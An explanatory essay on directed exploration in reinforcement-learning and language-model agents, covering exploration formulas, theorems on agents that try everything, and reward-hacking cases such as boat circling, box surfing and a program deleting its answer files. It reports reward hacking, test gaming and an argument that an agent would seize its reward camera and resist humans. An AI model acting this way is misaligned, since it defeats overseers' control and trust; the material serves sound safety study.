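# Directed exploration as a risk-relevant capability in reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

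## What directed exploration is and why it may matter for risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In each state, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each state. Training often runs in episodes, which are attempts that each start afresh and stop at some event or time limit. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) illustrates this with a small grid. The agent starts in one corner, loses 1 point for an ordinary step, loses 100 if it walks off a cliff and gains 50 if it reaches the goal. The episode ends when the agent walks off the cliff or reaches the goal.

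Suppose the agent has found, after some falls, one long, safe route to the goal. It can keep taking that route for a reliable reward, or it can step into a cell it has never entered, which may be a shortcut or the cliff. Researchers call the first choice exploitation and the second exploration. (Exploitation here is unrelated to an exploit, a word from computer security for any use of a flaw in a reward, a test or a computer system.) Exploring usually means giving up some immediate reward. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* defines exploration actions as those that gather information and may be worse than the best known action, but let the agent act better later.

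### Exploring by chance and exploring on purpose

The simplest way to explore is to add randomness. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action with the best record but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. Under Boltzmann exploration, the agent samples from all its actions, favouring the promising ones, and a number called the temperature sets how strongly it favours them. Language models also have a sampling temperature. At zero, the model always produces the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it chooses less likely words more often. The randomness in these rules does not depend on what the agent has already tried. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a Boltzmann policy explores equally widely in all states, including those the agent has visited a thousand times.

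Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, called such methods undirected and contrasted them with directed exploration, in which an agent chooses actions because it expects them to reveal something it does not know. Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, had earlier compared the two on a simulated robot that had to get round an obstacle to a goal, with two equally good paths available. With random actions, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the controller it learned found no path. A robot that only exploited, after a little randomness at the start, learned one path and crashed 11,000 times in 15,000 runs. The directed robot used a second network to predict where its model of the room was still inaccurate, and it steered towards those places. It learned both paths and crashed about 4,000 times in 15,000 runs. Part of the reduction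 in crashes came from a switch that turned exploration off when the robot predicted a collision, so the comparison is not purely one of directed against random search. The task is also a toy problem, and Thrun and Moller warned that their method tries to cover more or less the whole space, which is hopeless when the space is large.

### Three formulas

Directed methods differ in how they put a number on what the agent does not know. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed an upper-confidence-bound rule that always plays the machine *j* with the highest value of

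$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}}$$

where the first term is the machine's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has played it and *t* is the number of plays in total. The square root is large for a machine the agent has hardly touched. Take an agent that has played one machine 96 times for an average of 0.6 and another 4 times for an average of 0.4. The scores come to about 0.91 and 1.92, so the rule picks the machine that looks worse, because the agent has so little evidence that it is.

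Auer and colleagues proved that the rule's regret, the reward lost by not always playing the best machine, grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. The ε-greedy rule with a constant ε keeps losing a fixed amount per play. In their experiments, however, undirected exploration was competitive on bandits, which are shallow problems. A version of ε-greedy whose randomness shrank over time did best in almost every test, provided it was tuned well for that problem.

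A second method pays the agent a bonus for novelty. In the form that Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, took as their starting point, the bonus for taking action *a* in state *x* is

$$\beta \, N(x,a)^{-1/2}$$

where *N* counts how often the agent has done so before and β sets the strength. After four visits the bonus has fallen to half of β, after a hundred to a tenth. The bonus enters the calculation of long-run value, which means that a familiar corridor becomes attractive if it leads to an unfamiliar room. Raw counts are useless in a video game, where the same screen almost never comes up twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore trained a model to assign each screen a probability, and worked out a "pseudo-count" from how much that probability rose after one more sighting: a large rise means a novel screen. They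 tried it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most published agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames their agent was moving consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

The third quantity is expected information gain. Here the agent holds a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work, written θ, and prefers the action that it expects to change that distribution most. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, write it in essentials as

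$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid \text{history}, a, s') \,\big\|\, p(\theta \mid \text{history})\big) \Big]$$

Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and *s'* is the state that follows the action. If a door leads to one of two places that the agent considers equally likely, opening it once yields one bit of information and opening it again yields none. The advantage of this measure over plain surprise is that tossing a coin the agent already knows is fair also yields none, even though each toss is unpredictable. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so Houthooft and colleagues approximated it and added the result to the ordinary reward.

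The formulas are closely related. Bellemare and colleagues proved that information gain can never exceed one divided by the pseudo-count, so both novelty and information gain shrink as the agent gathers experience. An agent following the upper-confidence-bound rule looks for reward. Novelty or information gain alone would lead an agent to a flaw, but the agent would leave once the flaw held no more surprises, unless it also received an ordinary reward for staying.

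Standard language models don't explicitly compute any of these quantities, so researchers have to identify directed exploration from the models' behaviour. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) define exploration as deliberately gathering information to evaluate alternatives and reduce uncertainty. They set the temperature to zero in many of their trials so that random variation couldn't be mistaken for deliberate search.

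### An exploit ten steps deep

Suppose an agent must take ten correct actions in a row to reach an exploit. It has four choices at each step, a wrong choice ends the episode, and it gets no reward before the tenth step. An agent that chooses uniformly at random succeeds with probability (1/4)^10, so it needs about 1.05 million episodes on average. An agent that remembers which choices ended its earlier episodes and does not repeat them can fail at most three times at each step, because after three failures only one choice remains. At worst, it fails 30 times and succeeds in the 31st episode. If the right choice is equally likely to be any of the four, it needs 16 episodes on average.

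The ε-greedy rule doesn't help here, because the agent has no reward to exploit until its first success. A higher temperature doesn't help either, because it only brings the agent closer to uniform play, which needs a million episodes. According to Langford, when each wrong action sends the agent back to the start of the chain, the number of tries that random exploration needs grows exponentially with the chain's length. The best directed algorithm he describes needs a number of tries roughly proportional to states times actions, which here would be 40, and he cites a proof that no algorithm can do better in general.

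The example depends heavily on two features. The first is that the environment reveals each mistake immediately. If every episode ran the full ten steps before reporting failure, perfect memory would only keep the agent from repeating failed sequences, and the average would drop from 1.05 million to about 524,000. Real flaws differ in this respect, and skill at exploring helps far more with those that reveal partial progress, like a lock that clicks at each correct digit, than with those that don't, like a login page that gives the same response to every wrong password.

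The other feature is that the agent starts with no prior knowledge. An agent whose habits or prior knowledge lead it to pick the right action 80% of the time at each step succeeds in about one episode in nine, with no memory and no directed exploration. That is faster than the careful searcher, which takes 16 episodes on average. This matters a great deal for language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text about software, games and how people cheat at both. When such a model finds a deep flaw quickly, it may have explored well, or its training may have already made the right actions likely.

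### Where exploration happens

The search in this example could happen during training, within a single task, or across many parallel attempts. People often discuss these as if they were the same ability.

Training-time exploration is the variety in a model's behaviour during training, and the training algorithm reinforces whichever behaviours earn reward. The variety may come from sampling temperature alone. For example, GRPO, a training algorithm for language models, samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Behaviours found this way last because reinforcing them changes the model's weights.

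In-context exploration happens while the model's weights stay fixed. The model uses what it has seen so far in the current task to choose what to try next, and the list of failed choices is kept in its context, the text it is working from. The list disappears when the task ends unless the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory, has saved it. Meta-reinforcement learning trains models over many tasks so that they learn to explore this way.

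Many copies of a model can also try the same task in parallel. If the copies share nothing, a million independent random attempts at the ten-step exploit have about a 61% chance of including at least one success. Copies that pool what they learn need far fewer attempts. Four copies finish within ten rounds if each tries a different action at the first unsolved step and they share their results after every round.

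Evidence about one of these settings does not carry over to another. A model may have found a reward hack by chance during a million training episodes and still, with its weights fixed, keep repeating the same failed approach within one task. Conversely, Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite work in which models explore in context after training on data from other reinforcement-learning agents or on expert demonstrations, so they may never have had to discover the skill by their own trial and error. A single exploit among a thousand independent attempts is consistent with a one-in-a-thousand accident, but one reached on the fifth try, after four failures that each ruled something out, is evidence of directed search.

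### The risk claim and its parts

Designers can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they train and judge agents on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. The argument that directed exploration is relevant to risk is that an agent that explores well will be better at finding security holes in the computer systems around it and reward hacks, meaning behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. It will also find plans that its designers did not anticipate. These plans may reach the goal by a route that nobody thought to forbid, without exploiting any flaw in the score or the software.

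The reasoning behind all three is much the same. Designers fix the flaws they find, so the remaining flaws tend to be in states that ordinary behaviour and testing don't reach, and a bonus for unvisited states sends an agent there. None of the formulas above includes a term for whether anyone wanted the agent to visit those states. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves something like the limiting case. Under a stated assumption about the world, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it.

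There are good reasons to doubt that this settles the question for real systems. An agent that explores well also finds the intended solution sooner, and may then have less to gain from a hack. Many flaws are shallow enough for random sampling to find, so directed search adds little in those cases. Prior knowledge can also replace exploration, as in the 80% case. How much these objections matter is an empirical question, which is easier to answer if the claim is split into steps that experimenters can test separately.

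| Step | Reward hack | Security hole | Unanticipated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | The agent enters a state where the score and the task come apart | The agent sends the input that triggers the fault | The agent tries a route outside the expected ones |
| Recognising | It registers that the score rose without the work | It registers that it now has access it lacked before | It registers that the route leads to the goal |
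| Using | It takes the score | It acts through the opening | It carries the plan through |
| Repeating | It does the same in later episodes | It tries the fault again, or on another machine | It prefers this route the next time |

An experimenter can measure how readily an agent reaches a flawed state by counting the episodes until it first does so, with the exploration bonus on and off. A change in behaviour after first contact suggests that the agent recognises the flaw. The easiest way to study whether it uses the flaw is to place the flaw directly in front of it, so that it doesn't have to search. To study whether it repeats the behaviour, the experimenter can follow it through later episodes.

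Better exploration mainly raises an agent's chance of reaching a flaw, so its effect depends on whether reaching flaws is the bottleneck. For example, if an agent recognises half the flaws it reaches and uses half of those it recognises, raising its chance of reaching a flaw from 1% to 50% raises its chance of using that flaw from 0.25% to 12.5%. If it already reached the flaw 90% of the time, perfect exploration would raise the chance of use only from 22.5% to 25%.

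Training complicates this because a model can learn to exploit a flaw without recognising it. The training algorithm reinforces high-scoring behaviour whether or not the model represents it as exploiting a flaw, so a hack that the model finds by chance can become a habit.

It also matters whether a test measures capability, which is what a system can do when it tries or is asked, or propensity, which is how often it does so unasked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a mild example using the 2023 version of GPT-4. Given a plain description of a five-armed bandit, the model never chose the best arm again after some early rounds in more than 60% of runs. It explored well when the prompt hinted that it should explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a running summary of results. The model may therefore have had the capability but lacked the propensity. However, it failed when given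 the same prompt without the summary, so part of the improvement came from help with the task rather than encouragement to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues allow for both interpretations.

The same ambiguity affects exploits. If an agent breaks into a system when a tester tells it to, the tester learns what the agent can do but very little about how often it would try unprompted. Months of use without incident are evidence about the agent's propensity under those conditions, but they don't establish an upper limit on its capability. An agent with a strong propensity to explore also may not have a propensity to use what it finds. For example, an agent that searches a system for vulnerabilities and reports each one to the owner is reaching and recognising them without exploiting them.

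## What theory says about agents that explore thoroughly

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about an extreme case of thorough exploration. The agent acts forever without restarts and receives rewards between 0 and 1. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate from the history so far, so it may contain traps, change its rules or never return to the same state.

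The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V^π for the value of the agent's policy π in an environment ν, and V* for the value of the best policy, one that knows ν from the start. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

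with probability 1, where *h* is the history up to step *t*. Under the weak version only the average of this gap over time has to vanish, so the agent may keep making costly detours as long as they become rare.

The standard is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent only with the best that could be done from its current situation. An agent that has fallen down a well counts as optimal if it does as well as anyone could at the bottom. Stricter standards compare it with an agent that never fell in. Theorists already knew that agents meeting those stricter standards fall into traps where traps exist. Cohen and colleagues showed that meeting even the lenient standard is enough to doom an agent.

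### Why the agent must keep trying everything

Suppose an agent works in a building with a red lever, which it has pulled 50 times to no benefit and will never pull again. Now imagine a second building, also computable, that is identical except that the 51st pull brings maximal reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both buildings, so it behaves the same in both and stays permanently short of the best possible value in the second. It is therefore not optimal in every computable environment, and the same argument applies if it stops after any other finite number of pulls. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal in every computable environment must keep trying every computable plan of any finite length, starting from any situation that a program can recognise, provided the situation keeps recurring.

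The proof needs an assumption called No Heaven, which says that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, meaning near-maximal reward from then on. Without this assumption, an agent that already had such a reward could leave the lever alone, because no other building could offer it anything better. The assumption still allows maximal reward now and then, even infinitely often.

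The theorem follows in a few lines. Call an event accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with probability at least ε. The agent must run that plan infinitely often, and after *n* separate runs

$$P(\text{the event has not happened}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at 1%, the bound is 37% after 100 runs and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Since the runs never stop, the bound falls to zero. So, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it. For weakly optimal agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

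### Destruction, and flaws in the reward

The theorem's title, about curiosity and the cat, refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether destruction means that all later rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Under either definition, the agent will destroy itself or lose the ability to. They call losing that ability incapacitation, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world with no way left to destroy itself must have lost much of its power. That label is an interpretation, since the theorem would also hold if someone had blocked the agent's access to every danger.

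If the event is that the agent raises its score without doing the task, the agent will eventually do so unless the opportunity closes first, perhaps because its designers repair the flaw or because it has already destroyed itself. The optimal value counts all reward, however the agent obtains it. So if a flaw stays open and yields more reward than doing the task, an agent whose value approaches the optimum must eventually exploit it. The theorem applies equally to the event that the agent reports the flaw to its designers. Such an agent needs no preference for harm to reach harmful events, since it reaches every event that stays within its power.

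A hack that permanently fixed the reward at its maximum would itself be a heaven, so the theorem's assumption that no heaven is accessible rules out worlds that contain such a hack. Strictly, then, the theorem covers only partial or temporary hacks. Cohen and colleagues add, however, that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible, so for those agents the conclusion extends to permanent, maximum-reward hacks too.

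Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that environments are ergodic, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Every mistake is then reversible. If the agent walks off a cliff, it loses some points and climbs back up, and a proof that it explores efficiently can count each fall as a small, finite loss. The assumption therefore excludes permanent losses, which matter most for safety. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with assuming that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm built on that assumption often does only slightly worse on real noise, whereas one built for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real one. Training in restartable episodes makes the ergodic assumption roughly true inside a simulator, but only for whatever the restart restores, which does not include a message the agent has already sent to an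 outside computer.

### Agents that meet the standard, and one that stops exploring

Simple random exploration is not enough in environments this general. Suppose an agent makes a random move at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, and a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected total number of random moves while the door is open is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent may well never try the door.

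Thompson sampling and BayesExp agents do meet the standard of weak optimality. Both keep a probability for every environment they consider possible and update those probabilities as they learn. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to these probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. If the environment it drew wrongly includes a large reward somewhere, the agent goes there and discovers the error. BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

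Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented the first agent known to meet the strong standard in all computable environments, provided it does not grow ever more far-sighted. They named it Inq, for inquisitive. For each length *m*, Inq works out the *m*-step expedition from which it expects to learn most, and at each step it follows that expedition with probability

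$$\min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \, V^{\mathrm{IG}} \right\}$$

where the second term is the expected information gain multiplied by a constant η. The first term caps the chance at 1/2 for one-step expeditions and 1/1,100 for ten-step ones. Inq also considers expeditions that it began earlier, and it decides afresh at each step whether to continue. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero as its predictions become accurate. It still never stops exploring altogether.

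Some very capable agents stop exploring. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by its beliefs, is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 may give nothing forever, or it may start giving 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. At the start, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns a probability of 102/103 to action 1 never giving a reward, and one more try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore gives up on action 1, which is the right choice given its beliefs, although it may be missing twice the reward.

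The theorem has limited implications for capability in general. An agent must try everything forever only if it needs a guarantee that holds in every computable world. An agent that explores only while the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss may still find flaws, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose, as a remedy, an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from watching, it hands control to a mentor, who might be a human. Otherwise it takes whatever action its current beliefs favour. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee's long-run value is at least the mentor's. The proofs assume that Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded and that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible.

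The experiment placed Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Those agents lacked the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the experiment shows that Mentee can make good use of safe guidance, but not where such guidance would come from in an unfamiliar world.

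The guarantee also has limits. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and that Mentee's exploitation could still end in disaster if it generalises badly. Nor does the guarantee cover flaws in the reward. A careful mentor won't demonstrate a hack, but if Mentee's model of the world predicts that the hack would be rewarded, nothing in its design stops it from acting on that prediction.

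### A reason to test the reward signal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a reason, missing from the theorem, for an agent to go after its reward signal in particular. Their thought experiment, which Cohen and Hutter also describe in an article for The Decoder, starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

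Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and ensure that nothing ever interferes. Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently powerful agent would spend all the energy it could get on doing so.

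The paper test is a pure form of directed exploration. It is worth running only if the agent expects to gain more reward from the result than it gives up by running the test. Suppose doing the task as intended yields a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would yield 1, and running the test means forgoing one step's reward of 0.6. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1% and has 1,000 steps left expects to gain 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 from the test, which is more than the 0.6 it gives up. With five steps left, it expects to gain only 0.02, so the test is not worth running.

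In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen went through the assumptions that the argument needs:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so takes account of the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out strongly biased towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
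4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its actions are rich enough for it to seize control of its reward and keep it.
6. It would win a contest with humans who tried to stop it.

Cohen acknowledges that these assumptions can fail. The third fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than one involving a planet, a computer and a wire, so the program would never test which is true. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and it asks a mentor to act when every option looks bad.

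One interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as void. Cohen replied that all the data would still fit a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "void" button. He conceded that enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and said he would like someone to find out.

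### Whether training produces agents that seek reward

All of this assumes an agent that picks actions to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes that training produces such agents. If a robot gets reward for picking up trash, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise trash, go to it and put it away. Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

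In the simplest training methods, an update changes the probability of actions the agent took, according to the reward that followed. If the robot never covers its camera during training, no update strengthens camera-covering, however much reward it would have brought. The robot may also come to avoid the camera, much as a person who values their present life may refuse to try an addictive drug. Wider exploration during training can therefore give an agent a flawed habit that narrower exploration would have prevented.

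Cohen's first reply, given to Hear This Idea, is that an agent facing new tasks, such as a series of unfamiliar video games, can't rely on a fixed habit. It has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. That observation reaches the agent through a physical channel, and the agent can interfere with the channel whether or not anyone calls the observation "reward". He also doubts that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without in some sense trying to.

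Cohen also responds to the claim that reward strengthens only what the agent has done. He argues that a training algorithm with a learned model of the world can test policies in imagined situations and reinforce what works there. Evolution, by contrast, learns only from real offspring, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. An algorithm that can foresee a similar opportunity to get reward can train the agent to use it before it arises. Turner's objection is also weaker against agents that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because their designers have made reward the target.

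The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Cohen grants that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same program. They still disagree about how strongly training favours the intended task over the reward signal when both fit the data, and neither thought experiments nor proofs about ideal agents can settle that. Turner's objection also doesn't address much of the risk argument, since reinforcement can make a hack habitual in a model that has no interest in reward itself.

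### Finite, pretrained agents

The results apply only partly to real systems. The cat theorem does not specify how long the event will take to happen. Suppose an agent explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, and every exploratory step is a run of the plan in question. By step one million, it will have made about 14 runs on average. It would need around 10^434 steps to reach the 1,000 runs that made the event nearly certain in the example with ε at 1%. An agent that stops learning, or whose task ends, never reaches the regime the theorem describes.

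The arithmetic behind the theorem does survive at finite length. If an agent tries a particular plan with probability δ in each episode, and the plan works with probability ε, its chance of at least one success in *N* independent episodes is

$$1 - (1 - \delta\varepsilon)^N$$

With δ at one in a million and ε at one half, the chance is about 0.5% over 10,000 episodes and more than 99% over 10 million, provided that nobody repairs the flaw in the meantime. For a finite agent, the chance depends on how much probability its exploration gives to the plan and how many attempts it gets. Directed exploration can raise δ for plans the agent has not tried, while training that makes a model's behaviour more uniform can lower δ to almost zero.

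Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, could strengthen or weaken the 2022 argument. Cohen and colleagues point out that a chatbot never returns to the same state as a conversation goes on, so guarantees that depend on revisiting states don't apply to it, and simple exploration rules may not work for it either. But a pretrained model may already know that a camera records whatever is in front of it, without having to test this by holding up a piece of paper. That makes the argument's first assumption easier to meet. It also weakens Turner's objection, because a model that can already reason about its reward may do so during training and have that reasoning reinforced. However, pretraining may also give the model a strong bias towards the task as people ordinarily understand it, in which case the third assumption fails.

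Short horizons weaken the argument further, because an agent with little time left gains little from the paper test. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour's reward trying to take over the world. But he adds that the relevant time may be how long the agent needs to break the clock.

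## Exploits found by novelty-seeking agents and search programs

The theorems concern agents that explore forever, but programs with limited time have already found many flaws in games and simulations. People often cite these cases as a warning about capable agents. They support the claim about directed exploration only where it found the flaw, and in most of the famous cases the program explored at random.

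### Chance and competition

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, but they get none directly for making progress around it. The agent stayed in a lagoon, circling to hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. OpenAI doesn't name the learning algorithm or say how the agent explored, so the case is not evidence for directed search. The agent may not have needed directed search, because each target gives points immediately and an agent that reached the lagoon by chance would start scoring at once.

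In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step the seekers earned 1 point if they could see any hider and lost 1 if they couldn't, and the hiders' reward was the reverse. The agents learned by PPO, a standard algorithm that samples actions from the policy and reinforces those that turn out well. They received no reward for exploring or for touching the objects.

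The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box moved with any agent gripping it.

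At 240 steps per episode, that comes to about 91 billion steps, so the amount of experience explains much of how the agents found the exploit. Competition probably helped by changing which accidental behaviors earned reward. Riding a box gains a seeker little while it can still use the ramps, but becomes useful once the hiders have locked the ramps away.

### Evolution

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy. Their program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to the weights of each copy and had each one play the game. It then averaged the weights of the 50 best-scoring copies, counting higher scorers more heavily, and repeated the process from the resulting network. Altered weights change a copy's behaviour for the whole game, so the program can find long, odd sequences of moves that step-by-step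 randomness would break up. The noise does not depend on what earlier copies have tried, so the exploration is still undirected.

In the game Q*bert, this method found two exploits. One agent learned to jump off the platform when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to replace the life it had lost. Another agent completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game never advanced to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

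The second exploit relied on an obscure bug and was rarely found. In the main comparison, only one of three five-hour training runs reached scores that high, and that run's final network still scored low in 22 of 30 test games. In another game, Seaquest, most runs of the same undirected method missed a basic rule and produced an agent that dived to the seabed, shot left and right, and soon died because it ignored its oxygen supply.

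*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Most of the exploits came from random mutation followed by selection on a score. GenProg, which repairs software by evolving its code, "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the test gave perfect scores to it and all its peers. An evolved five-in-a-row player won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed.

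Some of these flaws were very easy to find. Robert Feldt expected to need many generations to evolve a controller for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, but the search almost immediately produced controllers with near-perfect scores. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Random search also favours whatever is common in the space it searches. When Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, some did so by spinning, because far more controller settings produce spinning than the textbook solution. By the same reasoning, random search will easily find a loophole that many candidate programs trigger.

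Two of the anecdotes are closer to directed exploration. Both involve MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best performer in each cell. A candidate that does something new therefore survives even if its score is poor. One team disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could only push a box. The algorithm found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open and left it holding the box. In the other case, the grid recorded how much of the time each of a robot's six feet touched the ground. The team expected the cell for no contact to stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

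Both are unanticipated plans, not reward hacks. The mutations were still random, and the researchers chose the features the algorithm used to judge whether a behaviour was new.

### Random network distillation

Novelty bonuses give clearer examples of directed search. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used prediction error as the bonus, which is simpler to compute than the pseudo-count Bellemare and colleagues had used on Montezuma's Revenge.

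1. Give a neural network random weights and never change them. This target network turns each screen *x* into a list of numbers, *f(x)*.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen.
3. Pay the agent a bonus equal to the predictor's squared error, $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$.
4. Rescale the bonus, add it to the game's own reward and train the agent on the sum.

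The predictor learns to match the target's arbitrary outputs. Its predictions are accurate only for screens similar to those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen.

If the predictor has to guess what happens next, the agent may sit forever in front of a television showing static, because some events, like coin tosses, never become predictable. This failure is known as the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues observed it in Montezuma's Revenge when they switched to this prediction problem and kept the rest of the method the same. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could never know whether one more step would take it through.

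This is a reward hack of the exploration bonus itself. The researchers wanted the agent to seek out what it could still learn, but they rewarded it for prediction error, and it found a place where prediction error stayed high even though it had nothing left to learn. Random network distillation avoids the problem because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen.

Burda and colleagues compared average scores on six games in which rewards are hard to find:

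| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Predicting the next screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. This fits the earlier point that better exploration matters when the main difficulty is reaching the reward and the method is good enough to do so.

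Once an agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with hazards. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the novelty bonus, which doesn't measure danger, stays high for dangerous states because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

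A design choice may have added to this. The agent's estimate of future bonuses included those it could earn after "game over", because a curious agent that expects no bonuses after death becomes too cautious to explore. The researchers excluded later games from the estimate of future game points, because they foresaw that an agent might otherwise repeatedly collect an easy reward near the start and then die deliberately.

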